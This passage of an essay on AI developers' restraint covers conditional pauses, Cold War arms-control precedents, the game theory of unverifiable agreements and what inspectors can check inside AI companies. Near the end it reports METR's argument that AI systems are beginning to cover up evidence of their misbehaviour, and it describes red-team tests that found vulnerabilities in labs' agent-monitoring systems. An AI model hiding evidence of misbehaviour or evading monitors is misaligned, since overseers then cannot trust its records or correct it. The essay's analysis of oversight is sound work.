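Defenders of version 3 reply that stating a condition honestly is better than making a promise nobody would keep. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic already regretted some of its own. Thomas felt something like grief for the original policy but considers the new one an improvement. He admits that many employees, himself included, had let people believe the early commitments were firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

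Several critics concede much of this. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, though he wants the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a dangerous model waiting for release.

The defence is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty. A rival can learn from an honest condition what it would get by improving its safeguards, but learns nothing from a promise it does not believe. Candour does not, however, make a condition any more likely to be met. A company can honestly say "We will go ahead if anyone else does" and still be free to go ahead nearly always.

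Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit his prediction was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Eight months later, Amodei disclosed the training delay of at least six weeks. The delay may be too short to count as extended, but it is some evidence against the view that Anthropic will always find an excuse. It is not evidence that the new clauses work, because Anthropic did not invoke them.

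### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

At the end of October, Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) gave unconditional restraint a name, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). This is the view that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop whether or not it expects others to keep racing. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, pause together just short of superintelligence, and spend their whole lead on safety research. He argues that a company that stops now would use up its lead too early, because a month of delay would be more useful later, when researchers could work with far more advanced models.

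Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that anyone who thinks they are the good side could adopt this plan. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) asks what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. If every developer that considers itself careful speeds up to have more time for safety later, none gains any time on the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a fallback plan is worth having, but puts the burden of proof on people who keep building something that might kill everyone.

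In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also disputes the common assumption that a company will agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an actual one. A conditional pause requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do.

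Lifland proposes a similar plan, in which the United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but no faster than it had to. Both plans are close to an escape clause, since restraint is the default and ends if a rival races.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

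In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a scheme of this kind for the Cold War, which he called GRIT (usually expanded as Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction). He thought that each superpower was waiting for the other to concede, and that one of them could end the wait with a series of small steps of its own.

Under Osgood's rules, as given in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the side that begins announces each step in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and openly invites some form of response. It varies the steps across fields such as science, trade and arms, and keeps them unpredictable. It has to be sincere, because a pretence would soon show. It continues for a considerable time even without a response, but takes bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*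 (2013) adds that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

Unlike tit for tat, GRIT continues after a single unfriendly reply and lets a side answer a concession with one of a different kind. One side can answer a halt in weapons tests by building fewer bombers, so the two sides don't have to agree on which concessions are equal.

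The two-developer table shows why the steps start small. When both developers race, each gets 1 per round. If A holds back and B keeps racing, A loses 1, and if B joins in, A gains 2. Suppose A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is the sort of rival that will respond. If A holds back fully and gives up after one round without a response, its average gain over two rounds is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1, or 0.25. If A first takes a step a tenth of the size, and holds back fully only after B responds, the average gain is 0.25 × 2.2 − 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.48. (If A thought the chance was better than one in three, it would do better to take the full step at once.)

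This calculation assumes that a rival that responds to a small step will also respond to a large one, which may not be true.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the Soviet Union said on March 31, 1958, that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and would lose nothing if the others refused, while the Americans were about to begin a large series. Because the offer was conditional, each side was free to test until the other agreed, and both hurried through tests for seven months before the moratorium took hold in November.

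The moratorium then lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Both sides kept their weapons, and each had a good chance of detecting a large explosion by the other. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first and did not test.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, two days after announcing it would, and the United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. The Soviet series included a test of more than 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever, according to a Hoover Institution account. The Soviet Union had prepared the series while still observing the halt, and preparations were much harder to see than explosions. An AI developer could likewise pause training runs while stockpiling chips and data for a faster restart.

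### Kennedy's halt in 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" (State Department, *328. Editorial Note*). The pledge was conditional, although people usually call it a unilateral initiative. Its condition was an escape clause, so the restraint began that day and could end if another state tested. The Soviet offer of 1958, by contrast, had left testing as the default.

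The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its two main newspapers, with ten million readers between them, printed the speech in full, and the government let Russians hear the American broadcast without jamming it, according to The Diplomat (2014). Five days after the speech, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech, and on July 25 they initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In the following months, according to the website Russia Matters, each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs, along with modest troop pullbacks in Central Europe, without negotiating these steps in detail.

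Kennedy's first step was safe because the United States gave up very little by taking it. Both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962. The United States could go on testing underground, which it did for almost thirty years, and could resume atmospheric tests if anyone else did. It is also hard to tell how much the halt achieved by itself, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments.

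It is also not certain that anyone was following Osgood's plan. The Belfer Center says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards, and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, blamed objections from West Germany, the approaching American election, and the Soviet Union's enthusiasm. The Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, and Washington had to match them or damage the goodwill. A government or company that makes a first move may therefore face pressure to go further than it intended.

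### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to respond. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable cuts to Soviet tactical weapons, took Soviet bombers off alert and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Graben's *Superpower Nuclear Minimalism?* describes how such exchanges replaced the lengthy process of formal arms control.

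Bush risked little by going first, even if the Soviets didn't respond, because most of these weapons had lost their purpose and the United States was keeping thousands of long-range weapons. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance they were meant to stop, had dissolved in July, and short-range missiles in western Germany could now hit little except Germany and its newly friendly neighbours. Bush also had a great deal to gain from a Soviet response, since a failed coup in Moscow in August had raised fears that someone might steal or misuse the thousands of Soviet warheads spread across a collapsing country.

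Kennedy and Bush both gave up things their countries hardly needed at the time. Their success shows that a first move requiring little sacrifice can bring a quick response, even from an enemy. It is poor evidence about moves that require a large sacrifice, and advocates of GRIT have naturally chosen the cases that worked.

### Parallel action between the United States and China

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, has proposed that the United States and China take "parallel" action on AI safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends this approach for the dialogue that the two governments agreed to after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. Neither side would test its models, adopt safety measures or restrain development only because the other did. Technical experts from both sides would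 meet regularly to compare methods for testing models and preventing misuse.

MacCarthy and Schonander give an example from 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to say so, but neither made its policy depend on the other's, because each already thought human control was a good idea.

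Parallel action suits dangers that each side would want to reduce anyway. Neither government wants a chatbot to help terrorists build a biological weapon, so an American agency that develops a better test for this risk gains from using it even if China does not. And because neither side's steps depend on the other's, a trade dispute gives neither a reason to stop. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that premature and would postpone any limits on releases until the two sides trust each other more. Their approach cannot produce concessions that a government would regard as a loss unless the other side made them too, and both governments may see a long slowdown that way.

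### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers, requires even less contact between them. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. He also distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. GRIT depends on an adversary coming to believe in the first mover's good intentions, whereas a rival that thinks Anthropic is entirely cynical can still copy its practices because it wants to hire the same engineers.

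Some support for this comes from a critic of Anthropic. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed his first essay in September, encouraged steps across the industry similar to embedded evaluators.

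But rivals copy bad habits too. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, has the impression that OpenAI would be less committed to having AI improve itself if Anthropic were less committed to it. This is only one critic's impression, but the mechanism is the same as Amodei's, except that here speed attracts staff and investors.

### What a first move costs and whether rivals respond

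Much of the dispute is about the disadvantage of moving first and the chance that it changes what rivals do. With the payoffs used above for Osgood's scheme, moving first is worthwhile within a single round if that chance is greater than one in three. If falling behind meant a loss of 8 instead of 1, the chance would have to be greater than 80%.

People who favour conditional restraint think a company that halts alone would lose a lot. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, in which case a three-month halt would put it behind. Irving's plan reduces the loss somewhat, because the company keeps improving and selling products based on its existing models. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. It is still at the frontier, though a long halt might make it fall behind.

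There is even less evidence on how rivals respond. OpenAI made its promise on evaluators in response to a step that required little sacrifice. Anthropic's training delay will be a better test, but Amodei disclosed it only on November 30, after it had begun. Under Osgood's approach, he would have announced it in advance and asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to respond in some form.

If its rivals never slowed down, a developer following Irving's plan would end up racing, just like one with a conditional policy. But it would lose however many weeks it spent paused to find out what they would do.

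## Whether matching can last when it cannot be verified

A developer that pauses to see whether its rivals will follow needs a way to observe what they do. In the simple repeated game, the threat of racing forever deterred both developers from cheating because each saw exactly what the other had done. In practice a developer sees only noisy signs of what its rivals have done, such as a burst of hiring, a large order for chips, or a new model that is better than expected. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring. A developer may therefore miss cheating by a rival or wrongly suspect an honest one.

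### How good the alarm has to be

Suppose developers A and B play the same repeated game as before, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but neither sees the other's choice. Instead, both hear an alarm that may sound at the end of each round. It sounds with probability *d* if one of them raced, and falsely with probability *f* if both held back. They agree to hold back until the first alarm and then to race forever.

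Racing for one round earns A an extra 5 − 3, or 2. It also raises the chance of an alarm from *f* to *d*, and an alarm ends a deal that is worth 3 − 1, or 2, more per round than racing. The deal survives each honest round with probability 1 − *f*, so with a discount factor of δ the whole stream is worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)). The loss starts one round after the cheating, which multiplies it by δ again. A therefore holds back if

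(5 − 3) ≤ δ(*d* − *f*)(3 − 1) / (1 − δ(1 − *f*)).

This simplifies to *d* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*. With a discount factor of 0.9, *d* must be at least 0.11 + 2*f*. If the alarm never sounds falsely, it needs to catch cheating only 11% of the time. At that rate, a developer that raced in every round could expect to go undetected for about two years if rounds last three months. If the alarm sounds falsely 10% of the time, it needs to catch cheating 31% of the time.

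False alarms count double because they shorten the life of the deal, which leaves less to lose by cheating, and because an honest developer might have set off the alarm anyway. If *f* is above 44%, even certain detection is not enough. If *d* equals *f*, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so A loses nothing by cheating, however patient it is.

A bigger prize for racing alone makes matching harder to sustain. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and shows how often the alarm must detect cheating. The last column shows the average payoff per round for two honest developers, who would each earn 3 if no alarm ever sounded.

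| False alarms per round | Detection needed if racing alone is worth 5 | Detection needed if it is worth 9 | Average payoff for honest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 33% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 2.83 |
| 5% | 21% | 53% | 2.38 |
| 10% | 31% | 73% | 2.05 |
| 20% | 51% | impossible | 1.71 |

So matching can last without verification in the legal sense. In this example, an alarm that sounds in 14% of dishonest rounds and 1% of honest ones is good enough, even though it misses most cheating. Industry gossip that accuses everyone 90% of the time is useless, because it accuses honest parties as often as cheaters.

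### Shorter punishments

Racing forever after an alarm is wasteful when the alarm may be false. With false alarms in 10% of rounds, the deal ends after ten rounds on average even if nobody cheats. As players become more patient, their average payoff under this rule falls towards what they would get with no deal, because they give more weight to the rounds after the first false alarm. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows this for a similar game.

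Economists worked out a better response by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. The price may fall because a firm overproduced or because customers happened to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

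In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all understand that a low price must be due to weak demand. They fight a price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, any firm could safely overproduce the next time and the cartel would collapse. Green and Porter used this to argue that repeated price wars may hold a cartel together, contrary to a common view that they show firms trying and failing to form one. The Joint Executive Committee, which set railway freight rates from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, went through several price wars and recovered.

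The same idea helps A and B. If the alarm catches cheating half the time and sounds falsely 10% of the time, they can race for five rounds after each alarm and then resume holding back. Five rounds is just long enough to deter cheating, and it raises their average payoff from 2.05 to about 2.46. Alternatively, they could draw lots after each alarm, with a 37% chance of racing forever and a 63% chance of ignoring the alarm. That gives them 2.5, the most they can get from any rule under which both always do the same thing.

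That maximum is 3 − 2*f*/(*d* − *f*) in this game. It does not depend on the discount factor, so once the developers are patient enough to cooperate at all, only a better alarm will make the deal more valuable. Halving false alarms to 5% would raise the payoff to 2.78, while raising detection from 50% to 60% would raise it only to 2.6. Inspectors may therefore add more value by avoiding false accusations than by detecting more violations.

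A price war is an odd model for AI because price wars benefit customers, while racing could produce a model that causes the disaster the deal was meant to prevent. Five rounds of racing would mean two companies hurrying to build more capable models for fifteen months. This is a strong reason to look for a different punishment.

Developers can avoid racing altogether if alarms identify who cheated. Suppose A and B each have a separate alarm with the same error rates, and a developer whose alarm sounds pays the other 2/(*d* − *f*), which is 5 here. Cheating raises a developer's chance of paying by 40 percentage points, so its expected payment rises by 2, which cancels the gain from cheating. Honest developers each pay and receive 0.5 per round on average, so both keep their full 3 and neither ever has to race. Each would rather pay 5 than lose the deal, whose future is worth 18 to it. B must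 have no influence over A's alarm, since B is paid whenever it sounds.

Checking more often does not necessarily help either. If A and B reviewed the evidence weekly instead of quarterly, each would care more about the next round because it would be sooner, but they would also have much less new evidence to review each time. In *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), Wolitzky describes work with Takuo Sugaya in which cooperation depends on the ratio of the evidence in each round to the players' impatience between rounds. Shorter rounds can reduce both, so the ratio may not improve.

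### When each side sees different signs

So far we have assumed that A and B hear the same alarm. Real developers mostly watch each other separately. A might hear something from a new recruit and B from a chip supplier, with neither knowing what the other has heard. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of such games to this lack of common information, though he reports that cooperation is possible in some of them.

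The difficulty is easiest to see if the two developers' signs are independent of each other. Suppose A and B both plan to hold back at first and to race later if they see a sign that the other has raced. A sees one. If A believes B is following the plan, A must conclude that the sign is false. Because the signs are independent, A also learns nothing from it about what B has seen or is about to do. Racing would only cost A money, so A ignores the sign. But B can work this out in advance, and if A will ignore such signs, B should race.

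Wolitzky shows that this argument rules out every plan that each side strictly prefers to follow, even if the signs are almost never wrong. The result no longer holds if the two sides nearly always see the same thing, because both then know when punishment is due. If A sees a bad sign, B has probably seen one too and is about to race, so A should race as well.

Theorists have found ways round this, but they are fragile. In one, each developer responds to only some apparent breaches, chosen at random. With a discount factor of 0.9 and nearly perfect signs, A would start racing after about 11% of the apparent breaches, which leaves B exactly indifferent between racing and holding back in every round. Pressure from an impatient customer or a restless engineer could then decide which B does.

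A more practical remedy is for both developers to announce what they have seen at the end of each round. They can then base their responses on the announcements, which are public even though the signs were private. The developers still need a reason to tell the truth. In the standard schemes, a player's report does not affect its own future payoff, so it gains nothing by lying. A shared monitor is simpler because it can announce one verdict to everyone.

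Without a shared record, the parties may also disagree about the past. Tit for tat and similar strategies assume that both players agree on who did what. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, an article on cooperation between states with conflicting histories, considers what happens when each thinks the other cheated first. Each believes it is owed an apology, so neither will offer one, and contrition cannot restore cooperation.

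### Misreading a rival's restraint

Random errors tend to cancel out over time, but a consistent bias accumulates. Suppose two states are cutting their missiles, and each matches the cuts it thinks the other has made but always counts two too few. A cuts ten, B sees eight and cuts eight, A sees six and cuts six. By the fifth reply the cuts have stopped, and at the sixth A builds two new missiles, even though both sides believe they have matched each other faithfully throughout.

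Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, built such a bias into a simulated arms race. Tacit bargaining is the attempt to influence a rival through actions rather than talks. A state might refrain from bombing cities in the hope that its enemy will do the same. In the 1980s, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and put half its bombers in storage, then give the Soviet Union six weeks to follow suit. Most of this would have been visible by satellite, which matters because a rival has to see an action to be influenced by it.

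Downs and Rocke drew on psychological research showing that people give themselves too much credit for shared work and others too little. They chose the size of this bias in their simulation because, they wrote, a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would be "historically naive".

They also tested a strategy called cautious reciprocity, in which a state answers a friendly move with a smaller one. If B has been adding six missiles a year and A suddenly cuts ten, B responds with the midpoint, a cut of two. B risks little if A's cut is a trick. But A, which hoped B would also cut ten, may conclude that its gesture failed, especially if it sees only half of what B did. Osgood's scheme allows for this by having a state continue its small unilateral steps for some time without a full response.

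In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson separate several kinds of uncertainty that this story treats as one. Intelligence may be poor, a rival may deliberately mislead, and accurate facts may still be open to interpretation. A government may also order restraint but fail to control its armed forces. An AI company could have the same problem if a research team kept using a model its executives had promised to set aside, and a rival could not tell this disobedience from bad faith.

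### Hidden trade barriers

The agreements of the 1930s needed no inspectors because tariffs are easy to see. But governments can also protect an industry in ways that are harder to see. In a simple economy, a 10% tax on buying a good and a 10% subsidy for producing it together have exactly the same effect as a 10% tariff, although neither is a trade measure. *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information* (Riezman 1990) used this example to argue that governments' ability to cheat with domestic policy limits any tariff agreement.

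Riezman applied Green and Porter's idea to trade agreements that countries can break secretly. Two countries agree on low protection and both watch the level of imports, which falls if either one secretly protects its industries. If imports fall below an agreed level, both countries raise tariffs for a while, and this threat can sustain some cooperation. A bill that Congress considered in the 1980s would have worked similarly, raising tariffs on Japan whenever its trade surplus with the United States exceeded a set level.

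But when Riezman used the terms of trade instead of imports to trigger punishment, cooperation failed. A country that cheats shifts the terms of trade in its own favour, so the two countries' cheating has opposite effects. If any large shift triggers punishment for both, a country may be punished for a shift that only its rival could have caused, and complying does little to protect it. For AI developers, the gap between their best models has the same flaw, because it widens when the leader cheats and narrows when the follower does. Their combined demand for computing power is more like imports, since cheating by either one increases it.

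*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) examines what a third party can add. In its model, each country sees its own uncertain signs of the other's hidden trade barriers. If a sign is bad enough, the country openly imposes a tariff, and a tariff war follows. Imposing the tariff openly solves one problem, because the other country knows at once that a punishment has begun.

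A country that accuses another of violating a trade agreement can profit from imposing a tariff before the other side responds. It will invent violations to get that profit if the trade war that follows is too short, and keep quiet about real ones to avoid the war if it is too long. Only a narrow range of punishments makes honesty worthwhile. An AI developer that could resume training whenever it suspected its rival of breaking an agreement would face the same temptation to be suspicious.

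In the second half of the analysis, Park lets the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide whether a violation has occurred. He assumes that it has no better information than the countries and cannot force them to do anything. It still helps because it gains nothing from a false accusation, which lets the countries set punishments of any length. When the signs of a violation are accurate enough that punishment is rare, the best punishment is very short and falls only on the suspect, but when the signs are poor and punishment is frequent, the best available threat is a permanent tariff war. Park's calculations suggest that a monitor helps most when the information is already fairly good, so an AI monitor with no real access to the companies might contribute little.

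Park also finds that countries relying on their own signs of cheating do better to tolerate a little of it than to aim for the freest trade they could sustain, which would require triggering expensive trade wars too often. The United States has done something like this with foreign piracy, reserving sanctions for the worst offenders and putting many lesser ones on a watch list.

Sometimes the hidden fact is a party's reason for breaking the rule. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers governments that each know privately how much pressure they face at home to protect an industry. An escape clause for emergencies would then give every government a reason to claim an emergency. WTO rules discourage this by making a country that has used emergency protection for a product normally wait at least two years, and longer if the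 protection lasted longer, before protecting that product the same way again. A developer that invokes an escape clause on evidence only it has seen could likewise lose the right to invoke the clause again for a while.

### The naval treaties

Naval arms limits were a long test of matching without inspectors. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The American, British and Japanese navies accepted total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty gave no government the right to inspect another's shipyards. Governments were supposed to report the dimensions of new ships, and their rivals relied on naval attachés, published budgets and spies to check those reports.

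The limit on the number of battleships held for about 14 years. A battleship takes years and thousands of people to build and is very hard to hide at sea, so *d* was close to 1 for any country tempted to build an extra one. The limits on weight held less well because a ship's weight is hard to judge from outside. Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than they declared. Britain learned about one by luck in 1936, when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs and proved to be well over the 10,000-ton limit.

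The powers also shifted their competition to whatever the treaty left open. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the powers promptly began building cruisers at the maximum size. The United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruiser fleets in a second treaty in 1930. France and Italy did not accept the new limits, so the three powers included an escalator clause. Any of the three that felt threatened by the shipbuilding of a country outside the limits could exceed its own quota after notifying the other two, which could then increase theirs in proportion.

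Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, openly seeking equality with the United States and Britain. The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement in March 1936, with yearly exchanges of building plans and another escalator clause. In February 1938 they asked Japan to assure them that it was not building battleships above the treaty's limits, and warned that they would take a refusal as a sign that it was. Japan refused. They invoked the escalator clause at the end of March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June.

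Their question was a simple and fairly good way to detect a violation. A government that was keeping to the limits lost little by saying so, while one that was breaking them had to lie or stay silent. They correctly took Japan's silence as a sign that it was breaking the limits. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid its size. But the warning came after the work had started, and the new limit still left the other navies' ships far smaller. The clause also did not stop Japan from building, because the threat of ending mutual restraint could not deter a government that already preferred an arms race.

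### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it signed the convention, the Soviet government was building a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover.

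In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Even such a conspicuous outbreak did not settle whether the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, because anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation, and Western scientists argued about it for more than a decade. Much of the truth came from insiders, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

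American compliance was just as hard to see. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to America, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former facilities in 1991. The United States therefore gained little reassurance from its restraint, because the Soviet side could not distinguish it from cheating.

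President Nixon's government had concluded that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones, so it had no strong reason to resume its program. American restraint therefore lasted without depending on other countries to match it. This makes the Biological Weapons Convention a poor precedent for any concession that an AI developer would want to take back if it learned that its rivals had not made it.

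Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put trade secrets at risk. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector may find suspicious things at an honest site and nothing at a dishonest one. The chance of an alarm when a country is cheating (*d*) is therefore too close to the chance of a false alarm when it is not (*f*).

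### What rivals can see of an AI developer

AI commitments range from the easily counted battleship to the disguised weapons laboratory.

| Commitment | What a rival can see without special access | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a public release | The release date | Number of battleships |
| Limit the size of training runs | Chip purchases, power use and construction, but not what the chips are doing | Weight of cruisers |
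| Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Almost nothing | Biological weapons |
| Not use a particular algorithmic advance | Almost nothing, unless someone leaves and talks | Biological weapons |
| Devote a given share of effort to safety | Published research and the company's own figures | Biological weapons |

A bargain over release dates would be the easiest to sustain. If A and B agreed to release nothing before June, a breach would be public within minutes, and false alarms would be rare. But each would still be free to use its new model internally, including to build the next one. Competition would move to what the deal did not cover, as it moved to cruisers in the 1920s. Internal use may be more dangerous than release, since Amodei's waiting period is aimed at models that speed up the creation of their successors.

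Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore among the hardest concessions for a rival to match with confidence. A company that broke such a promise would still release the same products on roughly the same dates. If its next model were unusually good, the cause could be cheating, a clever idea or more computing power. Safety effort is also hard to see, because nobody agrees on how to count it. A company can move engineers into a safety department without changing what they do.

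The question put to Japan in 1938 would be worth copying. Developers could agree to declare, on fixed dates, whether they had started a training run above a given size, and to treat silence as a yes. The declaration would have to be narrow, because many honest companies would stay silent if the question touched on trade secrets, and their silence would raise *f*. Inspectors could do more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that people stationed in laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

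Even without inspectors, AI companies leak more than Biopreparat did. Their employees change jobs often, and many have friends at rival companies. A large training run might well involve 1,200 people. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a breach in any given quarter, the chance that somebody does is about 11%, just enough to sustain restraint in the first example if nobody ever spreads a false rumour. If only 20 people know about an algorithmic advance, the chance is 0.2%.

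## What can be checked inside AI companies and data centres

Rivals may learn through gossip about a training run that involves 1,200 people, but probably not about a method that only 20 people know. They can get better evidence by testing the models a company sells, measuring its computers, or having an outsider read its records. As of late 2026, testers routinely probe public models and Anthropic has just begun to let outside evaluators in, but engineers have yet to build much of the equipment for measuring computers.

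### The evidence for each promise

A model's release date is public, but the date a company starts using it internally is not. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees as one of the most useful dates an evaluator can learn. Some models used internally never go on sale, so they have no public date.

Anyone with an account can test the safeguards on a public model by requesting help that the company has promised to block, in many different wordings, and counting how often the model provides it. A single success proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but a run of failed attempts is weak evidence that it can't. If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a tester who makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing. The company may also weaken a safeguard the day after the test, or switch it off for selected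 customers.

A large training run leaves traces outside the company, such as chip orders and power demand, but the best evidence is the company's own log of which jobs ran on which chips, which normally only employees can see. Even with the log, an inspector and a company may disagree about what counts as a run. For example, a company that has promised not to start a new run could keep training an old model for months with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

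An inspector can check a waiting period using access logs, which record who used a new model, when, and for which project. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so the inspector also has to judge the purpose of the work. An engineer who studies the new model's mistakes for safety reasons may also learn how to train a better model. The logs can be wrong even if no human has lied. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, argued in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that companies should therefore protect their recording tools.

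Outsiders can see almost nothing of how much of its computing power a company spends on AI research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An insider can see the totals but still has to trust how the company labels each use. A company that promised to spend at most 40% of its computing power on AI research but actually spent 50% could meet the limit on paper by relabelling a fifth of that research as safety work or product testing.

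The security of model weights is even harder to check, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so a company may not know about the theft. The main evidence is how well a company's defences hold up when friendly experts attack them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and another did the same at OpenAI with someone from the safety group Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. But they dealt mainly with systems that monitor AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how either company would fare against a foreign intelligence service. Publishing full details of a company's defences would also help thieves, so rivals can expect only a summary.

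### Evaluators with badges

For most of these promises, the useful evidence is in company records. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would have employee-like access to those records. They would check safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called these evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

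Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

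OpenAI promised in September to follow Anthropic, but by early November the closest thing METR had listed was a three-week test of only OpenAI's monitoring system. Google and Meta have done less, but both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot earlier in the year, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

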